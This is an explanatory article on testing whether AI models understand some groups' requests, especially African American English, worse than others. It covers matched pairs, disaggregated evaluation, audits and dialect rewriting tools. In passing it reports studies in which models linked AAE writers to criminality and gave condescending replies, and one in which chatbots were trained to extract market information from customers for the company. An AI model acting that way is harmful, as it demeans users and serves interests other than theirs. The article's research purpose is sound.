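# Testing whether AI models understand some groups' requests worse than others: disaggregated and counterfactual evaluation

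## What unequal understanding is and three ways to test for it

A language model understands people unequally when it responds correctly to a request worded one way but not to the same request worded another way. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) gives one example from Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app. On a jacket's product page, Rufus answered "is this jacket machine washable?" by naming the fabric and giving the care instructions, but it answered "this here jacket machine washable?" with links to other jackets.

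Both questions have the same intent, because in each the user wants to know whether this jacket can go in a washing machine. Intent is what the user would confirm they want the model to find out, produce or do. A model understands the intent if it acts on it, whether or not the resulting answer is good. Rufus treated the second question as a search for jackets, which the user hadn't asked for. The example describes Rufus when Harvey and colleagues tested it. Amazon has since upgraded the underlying models and, in May 2026, renamed the assistant Alexa for Shopping.

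The two questions differ in dialect, a variety of a language with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. The first is in standard American English (SAE), the variety used in formal American writing and the usual baseline in these studies. The second is in African American English (AAE), which many Black Americans speak and some papers call African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

AAE has rules, and the jacket question follows them. APiCS's *Survey chapter* on AAE, part of an online atlas of pidgin and creole languages, lists "He in your group?" as an ordinary yes-no question meaning "Is he in your group?" Speakers may leave out an auxiliary such as "is" in these questions, but they generally keep a modal such as "can". The linguist Pullum's *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes* explains that speakers can drop "be" only in narrow circumstances.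 They keep it in the past tense, after "I", when they stress it and when they negate it, so they can't drop "was" from "I was cool". Russian and Arabic drop the verb under similar rules. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) called the variety "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and rejected the label "broken English". A person who leaves "is" out of the jacket question has made no mistake, so a developer cannot blame the failure on faulty input.

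In these tests, a group is a set of users or texts that share a feature, such as a dialect, a first language or a level of fluency. The understanding gap between two groups is the difference in the percentage of their requests that the system understands. If a system understands 95% of one group's requests and 80% of another's, the gap is 15 percentage points.

Evidence about a group of texts may not apply to a group of people. Not all Black Americans speak AAE, and APiCS notes that some who do speak it use it only in certain close networks. Harvey and colleagues produced the second jacket question, which no shopper wrote, with Multi-VALUE, a program that rewrites standard English using dialect features that linguists have documented. They say that such prompts give evidence of bias against text in AAE, but that evidence of bias against Black Americans would require prompts written by people.

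### Misunderstanding, bad answers and prejudice

A model can understand a request and still answer it badly. Rufus would have done this if it had read the shopper's second question correctly but recommended a hot wash for a jacket that needs dry cleaning. A model can also misread a question and still produce something accurate and well organised, such as a sensible list of jackets, which a judge who looks only at the quality of the text might rate highly.

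Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, encountered this problem with email assistants. An assistant may identify the task, call some of the right tools and reply fluently, but still omit an action the user asked for. It may also fail because it retrieved the wrong email, which is a different fault from misreading the request and needs a different fix. A single success rate does not distinguish between these failures.

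Prejudice concerns how a model judges the writer. Harvey and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hofmann and colleagues gave several language models paired tweets, one in AAE and one in SAE, and asked the models to associate the writers with adjectives, occupations and criminal sentences. The models linked AAE to negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and greater criminality. This is a serious finding, but the models were asked to judge writers, not to carry out their requests, so it doesn't show whether they would have understood a request in AAE. In another study that Harvey and colleagues summarise, Fleisig and colleagues had native speakers of several varieties of English evaluate models' replies. Replies to the minoritized dialects contained more stereotyping, demeaning content and condescension. A condescending reply is harmful in itself, but a model can give one even when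 it has understood the request perfectly well.

One of these faults can cause another. Developers filter harmful content out of training data, and the filters disproportionately remove text by or about minorities, which may leave a model with less AAE to learn from. The biased filter would then make the model worse at understanding AAE, even if the model had no hostile associations with it. Causes like these are hard to separate from outside the model. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to an open-source fairness toolkit, therefore defines unfair behaviour by its effect on people rather than by causes such as societal bias or prejudice. An understanding gap is likewise a difference in outcomes, and finding its cause takes further work.

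### When people misread a request

People misread requests across dialects too. Warren Demesme told detectives who were questioning him about alleged sexual misconduct with minors, "why don't you just give me a lawyer dog". The journalist Rankin (2017) pointed out that a comma before "dog" makes the meaning clear. "Dog", or "dawg", is a way of addressing someone, like "man". Police in the United States must stop questioning a suspect who clearly asks for a lawyer, but they may continue if a reasonable officer would have understood only that the suspect might be asking. In 2017 the Louisiana Supreme Court refused, by six votes to one, to hear Demesme's appeal.

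The court did not explain its refusal, as ABA Journal's *Did suspect ask for a 'lawyer dog' or a 'lawyer, dawg'?* reported. The reasoning that made the case well known belongs to one justice, who agreed with the outcome and wrote separately. Crichton (2017), in *State of Louisiana v. Warren Demesme*, described an "ambiguous and equivocal reference to a 'lawyer dog'" and concluded that Demesme had not invoked the right to counsel. (Harvey and colleagues, who cite the case, attribute this view to the court.)

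Crichton appears to have joined "dog", a form of address, to the noun before it, and so misread an ordinary sentence. But he never says exactly which words made the request ambiguous. He also quotes the condition Demesme opened with, "if y'all think I did it", and cites an earlier case in which "maybe I should talk to a lawyer" was too weak to count. The dialect, the hedge or a low view of the speaker could each have been decisive. To tell whether the word "dog" mattered, one would need to see how the same justice read the same sentence, hedge included, without it.

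*Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested how well human listeners understand everyday sentences in spoken AAE. The listeners were certified court reporters in Philadelphia, who type the official record of hearings. According to Vice, 27 reporters each transcribed 83 sentences, from recordings of nine native speakers, and averaged 82.9% accuracy. Their certification requires 95% or 98%, on a test that does not cover nonstandard dialects. The reporters often could not show that they had understood what the speaker meant, and some errors changed who had done what in the record. Accent accounts for part of this and is absent from typed text, so the accuracy figure does not carry over to chatbots. The study still gives a reason for caution about human judges, because a judge who does not know AAE may make the same kind of error as the model when deciding whether it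 understood a request.

### Three designs

Researchers test for an understanding gap in three main ways, which differ in what they hold fixed.

A matched pair is two versions of one request that have the same intent and correct outcome but differ in wording or in a cue about the user. Counterfactual evaluation compares a system's outcomes across such pairs, and the change between the two versions is called the perturbation. Chen and colleagues vary only the wording. They keep the information or action requested, the supporting evidence, the names, numbers and dates, and the expected outcome the same, so a difference in results cannot come from one group asking for harder things. The design does not show whether anyone really writes like the altered version. Chen and colleagues therefore call their variants synthetic stress tests and make claims only about how the systems behave.

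*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines disaggregated evaluation as assessing and reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people. The system and the measure of success are the same for every group, but the requests may not be. When the requests come from users, groups may differ in the topic, length and difficulty of what they ask. If one group asks more tax questions and the system is bad at tax, that group will score lower even if dialect plays no part. Barocas and colleagues warn that spurious correlations of this kind can look like meaningful disparities. People in the lower-scoring group still get worse results, but retraining the model on their dialect would not address the cause.

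An interaction audit tests a deployed product, or examines real conversations with it, for unequal service. It covers the whole product, including any search system, hidden instructions and filters around the model, because that is what people use. An outside auditor usually sees only the inputs and outputs, so has trouble telling which component failed. With real conversations, the auditor also has to infer the user's intent from the transcript, because nobody recorded it beforehand. Barocas and colleagues avoid the word "audit" because in other industries it means an official examination with agreed actors, responsibilities and expectations, but Harvey and colleagues use it more broadly for an independent assessment that aims at accountability.

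Researchers can combine these designs. The jacket test was an interaction audit that used a matched pair, and it also shows why the exact perturbation matters. The second question added "here" and dropped "is", so it took a comparison of otherwise identical questions to identify the missing "is" as the likely cause of the different result.

### How an average hides a gap

Developers commonly report one overall score for a system, which can hide a complete failure for one group. Barocas and colleagues give an extreme example in which a test set has 90 data points from group A and 10 from group B, and the system gets every A item right and every B item wrong. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but its accuracy for group B is zero.

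Milder gaps disappear even more easily. The overall rate is each group's own rate weighted by its share of the test:

overall rate = (A's share × A's rate) + (B's share × B's rate)

Suppose that group B sends 5% of the requests, and that the system understands 95% of A's requests and 75% of B's.

| | Share of requests | Understood |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 95% | 95% |
| Group B | 5% | 75% |
| Overall | 100% | 94% |

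The 20-point gap lowers the overall score by one point, from 95% to 94%. In general, the average falls below A's rate by B's share times the gap, so the smaller B is, the less the same gap lowers the average.

The same arithmetic affects what developers choose to fix. Raising A's rate by one point adds 0.95 points to the overall score, while halving B's gap, from 20 points to 10, adds only 0.5. A team that tries to raise the average will therefore tend to prefer a slight improvement for the majority to a large one for the minority, even if no one has decided that the minority matters less.

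### Quality-of-service harm

Fairlearn defines a quality-of-service harm as one that can occur when a system works less well for one person than for another, even if it doesn't extend or withhold any opportunity, resource or information. This distinguishes it from an allocation harm, such as a hiring system turning down qualified applicants from one group. An understanding gap is one source of quality-of-service harm, but a system might also understand two groups equally well and still give one of them poorer answers.

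*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of how computing researchers describe harm, credits the term to Bird and colleagues and describes how such failures affect people. Much of its evidence comes from speech recognition, where one study found word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Users of voice technology said they felt annoyed and that the product was not meant for them. Some got no benefit from the product, as when a garbled message conveyed the opposite of what its sender intended. Poor service can also lead to an allocation harm, for instance when the technology processes job-application videos.

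Others did extra work to be understood. "I modify the way I talk to get a clear and concise response," one user said. Such adaptation makes a gap harder to detect in a company's own records. When a shopper has learned to type "is this jacket machine washable?" in standard English, the records show a successful exchange, and a count of failed requests misses the extra effort.

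## Measuring understanding separately from answer quality

A system can satisfy two groups of users equally often and still understand one of them less. It may understand a request and carry it out well, or it may misunderstand the request and happen to produce what the user needed. The overall success rate adds these two routes together:

P(success) = P(understood) × P(success given understood) + P(misunderstood) × P(success given misunderstood)

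P stands for probability, and "given understood" limits the count to requests that the system understood. Suppose that misunderstood requests never succeed, so the second product is zero:

| | Understood | Success given understood | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Group B | 80% | 95% | 76% |

In each group, 24 of every 100 requests fail, but misreading causes 5 of group A's failures and 20 of group B's. A developer who compares only success rates will find no difference between the groups, even though the system understands A's requests more often by 15 percentage points. Better execution would mostly help A, while B mostly needs the system to read its requests correctly.

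A system that misreads a yes-or-no question can still answer it correctly by chance, which can make the success gap between groups smaller than the understanding gap. Suppose the system understands 95% of group A's requests and 80% of group B's. If, for both groups, it gives good answers to 90% of the requests it understands and 50% of those it misunderstands, group A succeeds 88% of the time and group B 82%. A 15-point gap in understanding then produces a 6-point gap in success. Whenever both groups share the same two success rates, the success gap equals the understanding gap multiplied by the difference between those rates (here 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4).

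Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a similar decomposition in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. For each thing a user might mean, they multiply the probability that the model infers that intent by the probability of a given response to it, and add up the products. They argue that models do badly when users reveal a request bit by bit mainly because the models fail to infer the intent, since the same models do much better when given the full instruction at once.

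Their formula assumes that the original wording stops mattering once the model has settled on an intent, which is doubtful when users differ in fluency. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested 34 models on variants of real writing requests at different levels of fluency. The models' answers mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the prompt, though not its misspellings. A less fluent writer can therefore get a weaker text from a model that understood the task, so a study has to measure understanding and answer quality separately for each group.

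### Asking the model what it understood

Misunderstandings arise at different points, so detecting them requires different kinds of observation. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) reviews nine fields and distinguishes eleven mechanisms. For example, the wording may allow two readings, or the listener may fill in what was left unsaid using different background assumptions from the speaker's. A listener may also understand the words but mistake what the speaker is doing with them, such as asking, warning or joking. Rufus seems to have made this kind of error with the jacket question.

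The most direct check is to have the model restate the request and compare the restatement with a known intent. *LifeSim* (2026), a simulator for testing personal assistants, breaks the user's real intent into a checklist, and a judge model scores each item 1 or 0. For the jacket question, the items might be that the user means this jacket, wants a fact about it, and wants to know about machine washing. The restatement "The user is looking for a machine-washable jacket" would get only the last item right. The checklist shows which part of the intent the model missed, but asking for a restatement also changes the task. A model that would otherwise have answered wrongly may correct its mistake while writing the intent down.

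A correct restatement doesn't guarantee a matching answer either. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a model to list the possible interpretations of a request, each with its own answer. The model sometimes stated a valid interpretation but gave a wrong answer, or wrote a database query that didn't follow the interpretation.

One of their requests was "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. They rewarded the model for covering every valid reading of an ambiguous request and for not inventing readings of a clear one. On ambiguous database requests, the trained model covered all the valid answers 74.1% of the time. A model with almost 60 times as many parameters, which they only prompted to do the same, covered them all 18.3% of the time. But on clear questions about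 text passages, only 40.7% of the trained model's answers matched the correct one, largely because it added readings that the question did not support.

A list of readings shows whether the model can find the right one, but not which one it would act on if it had to give a single answer, as chatbots usually do. The length of the list is still useful in a matched pair. If a model lists one reading of the SAE version and four of the AAE version, the AAE version was less clear to it, even if both lists include the right reading.

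### Choosing among candidate intents

Researchers can avoid interpreting free text by giving the model a fixed set of intents to choose from. In *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech*, Blaschke, Winkler and Plank (2025) did this with commands for virtual assistants, such as "Remind me to call Stephanie on Tuesday". They trained models on standard German and tested them on the same commands in standard German and in Bavarian. Accuracy was 6.1 to 36.7 percentage points lower in Bavarian, depending on the model and the test set. On one test set, the text models averaged 93.1% for standard German and 59.7% for Bavarian.

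These were small classifiers trained for one task, so chat assistants may have a much smaller gap. The labels are also coarse, so a model can correctly choose "set a reminder" and still get the day wrong.

Multiple-choice questions with more detailed options can test whether a model understands an indirect request. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) keeps a question fixed and changes the situation around it. In one item, a timid guest asks a host sitting beside an open, drafty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The five options include "Please close the window" and the literal reading, that the guest wants to know whether the host feels cold. On 400 hard items, twelve models from 2025 or earlier scored between 45% and 67%, while people averaged 88%. Arai and Ren chose these items partly because models and annotators tended to disagree on them, so the result overstates how far models generally fall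 behind people.

The errors are still informative because some involved hostility that the speaker had not expressed. In one example, an older sibling asked a younger one struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but the model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

Indirectness matters for comparing groups because, as Abbaschian notes, speech communities have different conventions for requests, refusals and warnings. It also affects practical tasks. Chen and colleagues found that indirect phrasing was the only style that lowered scores for all three models on both email systems where they compared them. A multiple-choice test may understate the problem because its options, which real users don't supply, include readings the model might not have considered.

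### Comparing actions with the request

When an assistant uses tools, researchers can compare its actions with those the request required, as Chen and colleagues did with email. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes several ways an action can go wrong. An agent may choose the wrong tool, such as sending money when the user asked it to "request $30". It may choose the right tool but fill in details that neither the user nor the context supports. Or it may read too much into a vague instruction, such as paying overdue tickets when the user only asked it to "handle" them.

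Scoring a model's actions comes close to measuring what matters for service, but the scoring has to separate misreadings of the request from technical failures such as retrieving the wrong email. *SmartIntent* (2026), a study of home automation, uses a judge model to score whether a response kept the request's meaning, and ordinary code to check the device and settings. However, it gives no credit for understanding if the response is of the wrong type, so a model that understood a command but asked an unnecessary question would get the same zero as one that misread it.

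A model may also represent an intent internally without acting on it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, gave six open-weight models messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. An earlier sentence showed whether the person wanted recognition or criticism, and the final words were identical in both cases. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity could distinguish the two intents almost perfectly in all six. Yet three of the models respected the wish for recognition only 57% to 65% of the time, and otherwise offered unrequested feedback.

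When Kwon artificially strengthened the internal signal for recognition, those three models respected the wish 85% to 98% of the time. This suggests that the information was both present and usable. The person with the birdhouse was still poorly served, so this counts as a misunderstanding when measuring service. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because more training text in a dialect may do little for a model that already registers what its speakers want.

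### When the model asks a question

Suppose someone in a room full of jackets asks, "What size is that jacket?" The natural reply is to ask which one, but *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) reports that language models tend to pick a jacket and answer. A clarifying question would show care here, but a failure on a product page with only one jacket. Researchers therefore have to establish whether the request was unclear before they can score a clarifying question.

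Whether people ask for clarification depends on how unsure they are and on what could happen if they don't ask. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 125 participants choose replies to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" When the list of drinks was long, participants asked about the customer's preference more often if they had little idea what it was. When the list was short, they tended to name every drink. In a second experiment, participants who were given an instruction tended to ask more when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door. Tsvilodub and colleagues explain these results through expected regret, the amount a person stands to lose on average by acting now instead of first finding out what the other person wants.

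Some models ask clarifying questions far more often than others. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models office tasks with missing information, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. A model's question rate therefore reflects its general tendency to ask as well as its understanding, so comparing rates between user groups makes sense only within the same model.

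The timing of a clarification also matters. On one set of tasks, Gulati and colleagues found that supplying a missing goal after 10% of the work raised the chance of at least one success in three attempts from 40% to 78%, while supplying it after 70% did not help.

Unnecessary questions and missed questions are different errors. *CLARA* (2026), a system for querying cancer data, missed no question that would have changed a result, but it asked users 13 questions whose answers could not have mattered. A competing system interrupted users less but missed one important question. For tasks with missing information, *LHAW* (2026) treats a question as unnecessary if it asks for something the prompt already states. Both versions in a matched pair contain the same information, so a question that is unnecessary for the SAE version is also unnecessary for the AAE version.

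If a system asks clarifying questions, it can end up understanding two groups equally well but require more work from one of them. Suppose it immediately understands 95% of group A's requests and 80% of group B's, asks a question about each of the rest, and then understands them all. Group B's members have to answer a question four times as often. Each extra message may also take more effort for someone who finds it hard to write in English. A study should therefore report, for each group, how many requests the system understood immediately, how many it understood in the end, and how many extra messages people had to write.

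Fewer questions aren't always better for a group, though. A system might ask group A about unclear requests but guess what group B means, so B would get fewer questions and more wrong answers. Some questions also don't concern the request. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Proactive Information Probing*, trained customer-service chatbots to collect market information from customers for the company's benefit. Only questions whose answers could change the response should count as clarification.

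### Asking the user

Researchers can ask users whether a system understood what they wanted, but feeling understood is a poor guide to whether the answer meets the request. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation. Everyone saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the participant's brief.

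The people who answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They also accepted 52% of the flawed recommendations unchanged and spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each response, compared with 39% and 81 seconds in the other group. Their satisfaction was partly justified, because their recommendations followed the preferences they had just given, while the other group's preferences were filled in at random. But the planted errors were equally common in both groups.

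User reports also omit misunderstandings that users don't notice, which Abbaschian considers the most consequential kind. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar subject may not realise that the answer addresses a different question. If one group checks answers more carefully or is more willing to complain, its reports will show more misunderstanding even when the system treats both groups alike.

### Who decides what the user meant

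All of these methods need someone to say what the true intent was. In a constructed test, the researcher can set the intent in advance. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) starts from requests with labelled goals, such as translating a text, and labelled details, such as a city or a budget. It then makes only the goal vague, for instance by changing "translate" to "process", so the researchers know exactly what information they removed.

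People may read a test question differently from how its writer intended. GPT-4o wrote the situations in *DRInQ* to convey particular meanings, and Arai and Ren then asked human annotators what each question implied. They kept only items on which at least four of five annotators agreed. On the 400 hard items, the annotators' shared reading matched the intended meaning 27% of the time. Scoring against the intended meaning would have penalised models for reading the questions as people do.

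For real conversations, researchers often rely on annotators, who can judge only from the text. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two annotators judged whether 300 conversations had completed the user's task, and they agreed on 62%. Their kappa was only 0.25, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They disagreed mostly about conversations with no concrete task, such as a user just saying "Hi". *ShareChat* (2025) used a model to extract users' intentions and found that errors often occurred when people pasted in a text without saying what they wanted done with it.

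The user is the best authority on what they meant, but one statement of intent may not cover a whole conversation. *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) compared participants' declared intentions with the prompts they then wrote. In about 36% of the control group's conversations, more than half the prompts departed from the declared intention. The shift usually began with the second prompt, so researchers would do better to ask what users intend by each request.

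Some requests can reasonably be read in more than one way, and a scorer who accepts only one reading will mark the others as misunderstandings. Saparina and Lapata accept several answers and point out that disagreement among annotators is readily available evidence of ambiguity. A scorer can also give credit for a clarifying question. Both versions in a matched pair need to be equally ambiguous to people who know the dialect, or a scorer will mistake an unclear rewrite for a model's failure to understand.

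### Testing the measure itself

Construct validity is how well a score measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of language-model benchmarks, describes two of its components. Convergent validity means that a score agrees with other measures of the same thing, so measures based on a model's restatements, choices and actions should broadly agree about which requests it understood. Discriminant validity means that the score does not simply reflect something else, such as writing quality.

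Researchers check convergent validity, which is whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing, far more often than other kinds of validity. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) examined 50 tasks in which researchers used language models to measure something. It found convergent checks in 38 tasks, few checks of other kinds, and no reported validation in 8. Agreement alone is weak evidence, because two judge models that both favour polished prose will agree with each other.

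A multitrait-multimethod test checks both components by measuring several qualities with several methods. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied it to six personality traits and three methods. In 99% of its tests, the agreement between two methods on the same trait was statistically significant. But only 68% met all the criteria, which also required that agreement to be stronger than the correlations between different traits. A similar test for understanding would use several methods to score the same responses for understanding, quality and fluency. Two methods' scores for understanding should agree more closely than one method's scores for understanding and fluency.

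A score for understanding should not depend on how fluent or long the response is, or on how much information the model has about the subject. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, give the example of a model trained only on economic data from 2020. Asked about 2023, it may give the same outdated answer however the user words the question. In that case, the model has understood the question but lacks the later data needed to answer it correctly.

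If a model misunderstands less fluent writers more often, a good measure of understanding has to show it. One way to check that the measure ignores answer quality is to take a response that answers the washing question and make it clumsier, longer or factually wrong. Its score for understanding should stay the same, and a well-written list of other jackets should still get zero.

Kunievsky and Evans measure understanding without scoring individual answers as right or wrong. They say a model understands intent if it gives the same range of answers to different wordings of one intent, and different ranges to different intents. The second condition is needed because a model that always replied "OK" would meet the first. They gave five models estimation tasks in areas such as travel and personal finance, with ten paraphrases of each, and repeated every prompt 25 times. They divided the variation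 in the answers into the parts due to intent, to wording and to neither. Intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in the two smallest models and about 50% in the three larger ones, but the larger models were also more sensitive to wording.

Kunievsky and Evans suggest that developers track sensitivity to wording as a fairness measure, because wording often varies with dialect and education. Tracking it would show that phrasing changes a model's answers, but not which group is disadvantaged. They made their paraphrases by translating prompts through several languages and back into English, so the wordings are not characteristic of any particular group of speakers. Measuring an understanding gap requires wordings that are characteristic of specific groups, and evidence that each one keeps the original intent.

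## Rewriting a request in another dialect or style

Researchers who build matched pairs can get the second version of each request in four ways. A program can apply grammar rules to the original, a language model can rewrite it, paid speakers of the dialect can put it in their own words, or researchers can use text that already exists in two versions. A bad rewrite can make the measured gap between groups too large or too small. If it loses part of the intent, a model may answer the rewritten request correctly and still be counted as having misunderstood. If it leaves out whatever makes real requests in the dialect hard for models, the test will miss a gap that users experience.

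### How Multi-VALUE rewrites a sentence

Multi-VALUE, which produced the second jacket question, rewrites text using rules. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022) based the rules on the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE), a database of 235 grammatical features in 75 varieties that draws on the published work of 87 linguists. The atlas rates how common each feature is in each variety. Multi-VALUE has rules for 189 of the features and covers 50 varieties.

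Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, give the example "She is always studying". The program first parses the sentence, labelling each word's part of speech and its grammatical relation to the others. "She" is the subject, "studying" the main verb, "is" an auxiliary and "always" an adverb. Each rule then searches for a structure it can change. The rule that drops forms of "be" removes "is", which gives "She always studying". Another rule adds AAE's habitual "be", an uninflected form that marks a repeated action. With both rules applied, the sentence becomes "She always be studying".

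A tool that rewrites a request in another dialect can produce a grammatical sentence with a different meaning. "She is studying" may describe what she is doing right now, whereas "She be studying" in African American English means that she studies regularly. A model that responds to "She be studying" as a statement about her habits has read it correctly.

Multi-VALUE doesn't apply every rule wherever it can. It converts the atlas's ratings into probabilities:

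| eWAVE's rating of the feature | Chance of applying the rule |
|---|---|
| Pervasive or obligatory | 100% |
| Neither pervasive nor extremely rare | 60% |
| Extremely rare | 30% |
| Absent, or no information | 0% |

These percentages are a rule of thumb and don't come from counts of how often speakers use each feature. The atlas rates one unusual passive, formed with "give", as pervasive or obligatory in Colloquial Singapore English and as rare in Philippine English. Multi-VALUE would therefore use it at every opportunity in a Singaporean rewrite and at about three in ten opportunities in a Philippine one. That rate is high for a rare construction because, as Pan and colleagues explain, the tool gives uncommon features extra weight to stress-test models.

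The ratings may also be out of date. For *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) had linguists and native speakers re-rate the features for six national varieties, such as Irish and Nigerian English, and only about 34% of the new ratings matched eWAVE's. Another eWAVE-based tool had put "thou" into an Irish rewrite, and their Irish reviewers described the word as archaic. AAE was not among the six, so its ratings could be better or worse.

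Ziems and colleagues checked their rules by asking 72 speakers of ten dialects to mark ungrammatical changes in about 19,000 sentence pairs. Of the 92 rules for which they report accuracy, 74 were right more than 95% of the time, and the worst was right 82% of the time. But 29 of the annotators spoke Chicano English and only one spoke urban AAE, so the check is much weaker evidence for the AAE rewrites.

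### What full density does to realism

Feature density is the share of possible places in a text where a rewrite uses the dialect's features. Suppose a request has five such places, and the program changes each one independently with a probability of 60%. The average rewrite then changes three places, and only about 8% of rewrites change all five. At full density, every rewrite changes all five.

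Full density helps show which features cause trouble. Pan and colleagues applied single rules at every opportunity to measure how much each affected a model's accuracy. But full density doesn't reflect how people write. *VALUE* (2022), the forerunner of *Multi-VALUE*, changed its test sentences as much as its rules allowed, and cautions that the density of features "may appear exaggerated". Speakers use more or fewer dialect features depending on the situation, and a fixed setting can't reproduce that variation.

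Dialect features can be sparse in real conversation. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, took 100 five-turn excerpts from recorded interviews with AAE speakers. They used only interviews where the interviewer was African American and close to the speaker, because people often shift towards standard English with strangers. A linguist then looked for five well-known features of AAE. Habitual "be" appeared in 14 of the 500 turns and a dropped "be" in 32, and 37 of the 100 excerpts had none of the five features.

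By contrast, Multi-VALUE's default settings for AAE changed 97% of the questions in BoolQ, a set of real Google queries that Pan and colleagues rewrote. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the program can apply many more than five features and people may type differently from how they talk. Still, a test in which nearly every request contains dialect grammar represents a user who almost never writes a sentence in standard English.

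Rewrites with more changes per sentence also contain more mistakes. If each change is right 95% of the time, a sentence with eight changes has only a 66% chance of being entirely right. Ziems and colleagues saw this effect when they used a program to rewrite questions about short passages. The program changed 22% of the questions for Chicano English, and speakers judged it 82.7% accurate. For Indian English, it changed 85% of the questions and was judged 66.1% accurate.

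Some rewriting mistakes destroy the meaning. Oh and colleagues give an example in which Multi-VALUE rewrote advice about finding good restaurants on a road trip. In the original, a full parking lot is a good sign because it means "locals eat there regularly". The rewrite has "a good sign that eats there regularly", which leaves out who is eating. If a model failed to understand this, that would not show whether it understands the dialect.

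### What speakers do that the rules don't

Multi-VALUE changes grammar but not vocabulary or spelling, so it can't reveal misunderstandings caused by ordinary words. In an example from Oh and colleagues, someone asks a shopping assistant for red pants in size medium. A British customer wants underwear, but an assistant that assumes American English will buy trousers.

Ziems and colleagues argue that a model's results on their rewrites are a lower bound on its performance with the dialect, because the rewrites may contain more dialect features than people naturally use. They had speakers correct the Indian English questions, and models did slightly better on the corrected versions. But the speakers were editing the program's output, so the comparison leaves out any dialect features that the program's rules don't cover.

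Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, found the opposite for AAE. They hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning. They also rewrote the standard versions by rule at increasing densities. Even the densest rule-based rewrites lowered models' accuracy less than the speakers' versions did. A rule-based test can therefore understate a problem as well as overstate it.

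One likely reason is that speakers rephrase. For example, the standard instruction "encode the answer" became "wrap it up" in an AAE version, a change that no rule about verbs or negation would produce. The words that best distinguished the two sets of problems included "up", "gon" and "gotta", some of which are not well-known features of AAE.

A model might also fail because the rephrasing lost precision, rather than because of the dialect. "Wrap it up" is vaguer than "encode the answer", at least to a reader who doesn't share the idiom. To guard against this, Lin and colleagues told the rewriters to keep all numbers, logical conditions and technical details, and gave the programming problems to people with a background in computer science. Other AAE speakers checked that each version sounded natural. People who did not speak AAE then checked that the essential information was still there,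 with GPT-4o as a further screen, and faulty versions went back for correction.

These checks would catch a missing number more easily than a subtle ambiguity. Like the Philadelphia court reporters, the people checking correctness could misread a dialect they didn't speak. Lin and colleagues ruled out one explanation, that any unusual text confuses a model. They added typos to the standard problems until the text was as hard for the models to predict as the AAE versions, and the larger models they tested this way still did worse on AAE. To rule out loose paraphrase, researchers could pay people to rewrite the problems freely in standard English, then compare the AAE versions with those rewrites instead of the originals.

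### Text that already exists in two versions

Researchers can avoid invented dialect by starting from text that AAE speakers wrote for their own purposes, but someone still has to write the standard English version. The AAVE/SAE Paired Dataset begins with tweets that an earlier project's model rated at least 99.9% likely to be in AAE, based on their words and locations. Crowdworkers then translated the tweets into standard English. Hofmann and colleagues used the dataset in their study of prejudice. Harvey and colleagues later examined it and found that the pairs differ in more than dialect.

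The instructions described standard English as the language of formal settings. They told the crowdworkers to write out acronyms such as "lol", correct the punctuation and remove emoticons. In one pair, "ppl" became "people" and "that's" became "that is", which makes the tweet more formal without translating any AAE grammar. The workers were also supposed to keep all swear words except the n-word, but in over 10% of cases the AAE original contained more swear words than its standard English pair.

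The swearing is a particular problem for studies of prejudice, because models tend to respond to toxic prompts with more toxic text. In a test of understanding, the abbreviations and punctuation may matter more. If a model misreads "ppl", a researcher who uses these pairs will wrongly attribute the failure to AAE.

Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing the AAE tweets with non-AAE tweets from the same collection, which are probably just as informal. That would remove the difference in formality, but the two sets would no longer share an intent. Most tweets aren't requests anyway, so there is no correct outcome for scoring a chatbot's understanding.

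### When a language model does the rewriting

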